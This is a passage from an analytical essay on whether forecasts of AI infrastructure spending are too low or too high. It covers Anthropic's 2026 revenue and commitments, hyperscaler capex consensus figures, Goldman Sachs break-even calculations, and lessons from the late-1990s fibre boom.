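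Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) takes the figures from a securities filing. At that rate, Anthropic alone would take in $68 billion a year, two thirds of the $103 billion that S&P Global projected for all generative AI software in 2029.

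That projection now looks far too low for reasons like those in the mobile phone case, since it was made before there were large numbers of paying customers. But the figures in the same filing don't support a straight extrapolation either. Revenue grew by about 47% over the previous quarter, after about 144% the quarter before. If growth stays at 47% a quarter, Anthropic would take in $79 billion in the third quarter of 2027. If the growth rate instead keeps falling by two thirds each quarter, as it just did, revenue would level off near $21 billion a quarter. Both calculations use the company's latest numbers, and they differ by a factor of nearly four only a year ahead.

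The filing also reports an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, mainly because of expensive short-term computing contracts. Anthropic made a profit the quarter before, but it is now spending a little more than it earns, and much of its spending goes to the cloud companies. A forecaster who adds Anthropic's revenue to the cloud companies' revenue counts some of the money twice, as Gartner did with online trade.

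### A plateau after 2027

Vanguard's chart continues to 2030. The second forecast below comes from Lee and Greenbaum's *Tracking Trillions* (2026), which calculates how much the world would have to spend on AI chips, data centres and power plants if Nvidia sold as much as Wall Street expects. Goldman Sachs' full version of *Tracking Trillions* (2026) gives the yearly amounts.

| Year | Consensus, hyperscaler capex | Growth | Goldman scenario, all AI infrastructure | Growth |
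|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $777bn | 87% | $765bn | |
| 2027 | about $1.1tn | 42% | $1.01tn | 32% |
| 2028 | about $1.2tn | 9% | $1.22tn | 21% |
| 2029 | about $1.1tn | −8% | $1.39tn | 14% |
| 2030 | about $1.2tn | 9% | $1.58tn | 13% |

The consensus forecast is nearly flat after 2027, and its small rises and falls mean little because the figures are rounded to the nearest $0.1 trillion. Growth drops from 87% to about 9% in two years, far more than the rule for unexplained fades allows.

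Some analysts argue that spending growth will slow, though not that spending will plateau. Goldman's strategists expect the five largest American spenders to raise their capex by 54% in 2027, to $1.2 trillion, and by 12% in 2028, to $1.4 trillion, according to 东方财富网's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026). The Chinese news service 新浪财经 (2026) summarises the reasons as a growing need for outside finance and limits on infrastructure. Readers can check both reasons. The four companies Fitzgerald follows generated $62 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after capex, in the year to September 2026, down 70% from the year before. In the third quarter it was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta. In November, *Goldman Sachs sieht KI-Investitionstempo 2027 am Gipfel* (2026), on a German financial site, reported that Goldman still expected spending growth to peak in 2027.

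The size of the economy also limits AI investment. Goldman Sachs puts AI investment within the United States at $581 billion in 2026, or 1.8% of gross domestic product (GDP), and says that investment in earlier technologies of this kind peaked at 2% to 5% of GDP. Five per cent would be about $1.6 trillion a year. If hyperscaler capex kept growing at 42% a year from 2027, it would pass $3 trillion in 2030, so growth has to slow sharply soon.

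None of this explains why spending should stop growing in 2028. An average of many forecasts doesn't include the reasoning behind them, and the plateau begins exactly where the companies' guidance ends. For 2027, the companies have given only descriptions such as "accelerate" and "increase significantly". Beyond that, there is little except Amazon's statement that its cloud business can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would be very hard without more data centres. Analysts probably have good reasons to expect slower growth but have only assumed that spending will stay flat.

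Estimates for 2027 are already rising, as those for 2026 did. In June the consensus was $920 billion, or growth of 22%, and Goldman thought $1.1 trillion more likely. By September the consensus had reached $1.1 trillion, and Goldman had moved to $1.2 trillion. 赵 reports in *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？* that the combined consensus for 2026 and 2027 rose from $1.14 trillion at the start of the year to $1.89 trillion. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the research firm TrendForce, which also counts four Chinese companies, has raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%. Longer forecasts have risen too. Reuters (2026) reported in June that Goldman had raised its 2025–2030 total for four companies from $4.5 trillion to $5.3 trillion.

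Here is how the consensus capex forecast does on the eight checks. "Low" again means a warning that the forecast is too low.

| Check | Finding | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions in one direction | Estimates for 2026 and 2027 kept rising | low |
| Unexplained fade | Growth nearly stops after 2027 | low |
| Old product's boundary | Leaves out private AI companies and foreign ones | low |
| Prices held fixed | Consensus gives no quantities | ? |
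| Ceiling near present buyers | Consensus gives no ceiling | ? |
| Unstable base year | Estimates for 2026 agree within about 3% | no |
| No range | One figure a year | yes |
| Contradictory supply | Chip makers plan for much more in 2028 | low |

Which companies a forecast counts matters more each quarter. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) counts six listed hyperscalers, including Oracle and SpaceX, whose combined spending reached an annual rate of $1 trillion in the third quarter. Klein argues that Anthropic and OpenAI are also turning into hyperscalers, and quotes an Anthropic filing describing plans for dedicated data centres. If AI companies build their own data centres instead of renting from Amazon, AI spending could rise without raising the consensus figure. Goldman Sachs estimates that the usual figure for 2026 misses about $200 billion of AI investment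 worldwide and overstates the American part by about the same amount.

Goldman's chip analysts estimated supply by adding up what manufacturers say they will deliver. According to 张's *AI资本开支冲向1.7万亿美元，回报要达到什么水平才算合理？*, they forecast new AI data centres with a capacity of 20 gigawatts in 2026, 35 in 2027 and 57 in 2028, and investment of about $2.0 trillion in 2028. The bank's strategists, counting five American buyers, forecast $1.4 trillion for the same year. Differences in what the two teams counted explain some of the gap, but it is wide for forecasts from the same bank.

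The warnings deserve some suspicion because a forecast that is too high would pass nearly all of these checks. They look convincing now partly because three of them would have been right about 2024, 2025 and 2026.

### The case that the spending is too high

In 2024, Goldman Sachs published a collection of views on whether the roughly $1 trillion that technology companies planned to spend on AI in the coming years would pay off. It said the spending so far had "little to show for it". The $1 trillion figure was too low. Vanguard's numbers put hyperscaler capex for 2024 to 2026 at about $1.4 trillion, which makes it harder for the investment to pay off. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* summarises two of the best-known doubts. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects AI to add only 1.1% to 1.6% to economic output over ten years, because he thinks it can do only about 5% of tasks cost-effectively.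 The consultancy Bain calculated that the spending needs $2 trillion of revenue to break even, and that the most optimistic adoption would bring in $1.2 trillion.

Acemoglu's estimate of what AI can profitably do is based on prices and abilities that have changed quickly since he made it. Companies now pay one AI developer $17 billion a quarter, which weakens the claim that customers won't pay for AI but doesn't settle whether they will pay enough.

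Goldman tried to calculate how much would be enough in September 2026. The report covers six companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX) and the $1.73 trillion they are expected to spend on AI computing in 2026 and 2027. 赵 and 张 give the steps:

Required revenue a year = operating profit before tax + depreciation + running costs

- Average spending is about $863 billion a year, and a 15% return on that is $129.5 billion after tax, or $164 billion before tax.
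- About 70% of the money buys chips and other computing equipment, which Goldman writes off over five years. The rest buys land and buildings, written off over fifteen. Depreciation is then $276 billion a year.
- At $42 billion per gigawatt, the money buys about 41 gigawatts, which cost $34 billion a year to run.

The total is about $474 billion a year, or $1.42 trillion for 2028 to 2030. Covering costs with no return would take about $0.9 trillion over those three years, which agrees with the strategists' separate estimate that the hyperscalers need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year to break even.

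The 15% return is less demanding than it sounds because Goldman applies it to one average year's spending, while the companies will have spent two years' worth. A 15% return on the full $1.73 trillion would mean twice the profit, the same as Goldman's own 30% case, which requires $1.89 trillion instead of $1.42 trillion. The assets lose value as they age, so the fair figure probably lies in between. The life of the chips matters about as much. If they last three years instead of five, depreciation rises by $161 billion a year and the requirement for a 15% return goes from $1.42 trillion to about $1.9 trillion.

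How long the chips will last is disputed. Nvidia releases a new design every year, and each is so much better that running an old one may stop being worthwhile. Lee and Greenbaum call useful life the most influential assumption in the calculation. They also note that rental prices for Nvidia's older A100 and H100 chips still suggest lives of five to six years or more, though the current shortage may be raising those prices.

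Goldman cites contracts as evidence that the revenue will come. By the middle of 2026, customers had committed to buy $1.69 trillion of services that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had not yet delivered. The three companies' share of the required revenue is about $1.0 trillion, or 59% of these orders. But the orders must also pay for equipment bought before 2026 and after 2027, when Goldman expects the six companies to spend another $4.14 trillion in three years. 赵 also reports that a considerable part of the orders comes from a few AI companies, which can pay only as long as investors keep funding them.

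As an example of that dependence, Anthropic's filing lists about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, equal to some thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can afford this if its revenue keeps growing at close to the recent pace. But if revenue levels off at $21 billion a quarter, the cloud companies will be left with data centres built for a customer that can't pay for them. Anthropic also says it is building its own facilities partly to depend less on these suppliers.

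Other estimates of the revenue needed vary widely. LPL Financial (2026) found that an average hyperscaler cloud business earns a return in the mid-teens on consensus numbers if its revenue grows by more than 30% a year from 2025 to 2030, nearly quadrupling. Morgan Stanley, as 赵 reports, is more optimistic than Goldman and expects returns of 25% to 50%. At the other extreme, *$6T in annual AI revenue needed to pay off data center investments* (Cooter, 2026) gives a figure about thirteen times Goldman's yearly requirement. These figures cover different amounts of building over different periods, so whether one is alarming depends on which investment it is meant to repay.

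A shortage of financing could also end the boom before weak customer demand does. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports a projection by Arete Research that four hyperscalers will spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses generate. That spending figure seems low. If it starts in 2026, subtracting the companies' own guidance for that year leaves only a little over $1 trillion for 2027 and 2028 combined, while the consensus forecast for five companies is about $1.1 trillion or more in each of those years. At consensus spending, the shortfall would be much larger.

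Prices are the other weak point. Creative Strategies expects chip revenue to grow by about 260% from 2025 to 2028 but the number of chips to grow by only 25% to 30%, so nearly all of the increase comes from an average price that almost triples. Prices that rise because of a shortage usually fall when factories catch up with demand, and Lee and Greenbaum expect memory prices to do so. Early mobile phone forecasts were too low because they assumed fixed prices, whereas assuming that prices stay high raises this forecast.

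### How far the fibre boom is a guide

The fibre boom of the late 1990s is the obvious warning for AI investment. In December 2025 Goldman Sachs calculated that hyperscalers would have to spend $700 billion in 2026 to match the peak of that boom relative to the economy. They have now passed that level. In September the bank's strategists wrote that, on the consensus for 2027, capex would take a larger share of output than in any technology boom since the railways of the late nineteenth century. Seven weeks earlier, its economists had called even sharply higher spending comfortably within the historical range. Both can be true if the railways set the top of the range, but that is little reassurance because many railway investors lost their money.

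The evidence of demand is better for AI than it was for fibre. The fibre companies relied on one carrier's false claim about traffic, whereas AI companies now file audited revenue, and cloud companies report orders and their managers say a lack of computing capacity is holding back sales. Goldman Sachs also tracks early indicators, including AI chip rental prices and imports of chip-making machines into Taiwan and South Korea, and in August all of them were near the top of their range since 2022. If chips were standing idle, as most of the fibre was in 2002, rental prices would be lower. But these indicators are useful for judging demand over the next few quarters, not as far ahead as 2030.

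Some of the old mistakes could recur. The fibre companies overlooked how much more traffic new equipment would let each strand carry, and AI computing is also becoming more efficient. Meta told investors that it expects the cost of running its Muse model to fall to less than a tenth of its current level within a year. If use then grows tenfold, Meta will need all the data centres it planned, but if use only triples, it will need less than a third of that capacity. Lee and Greenbaum assume that cheaper computing leads to more use, as happened with cloud servers, and say that total spending will be lower if it doesn't.

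An AI overbuild would also differ from the fibre overbuild because most of the equipment has a shorter life. A fibre cable lasts for decades, so someone who bought one cheaply in 2003 could wait for demand to arrive. About 70% of AI investment now goes into equipment that Goldman assumes will be written off over five years. If demand came three years late, most of the chips would be near the end of their lives, so a forecast with the right total but the wrong date would be of little use to an investor.
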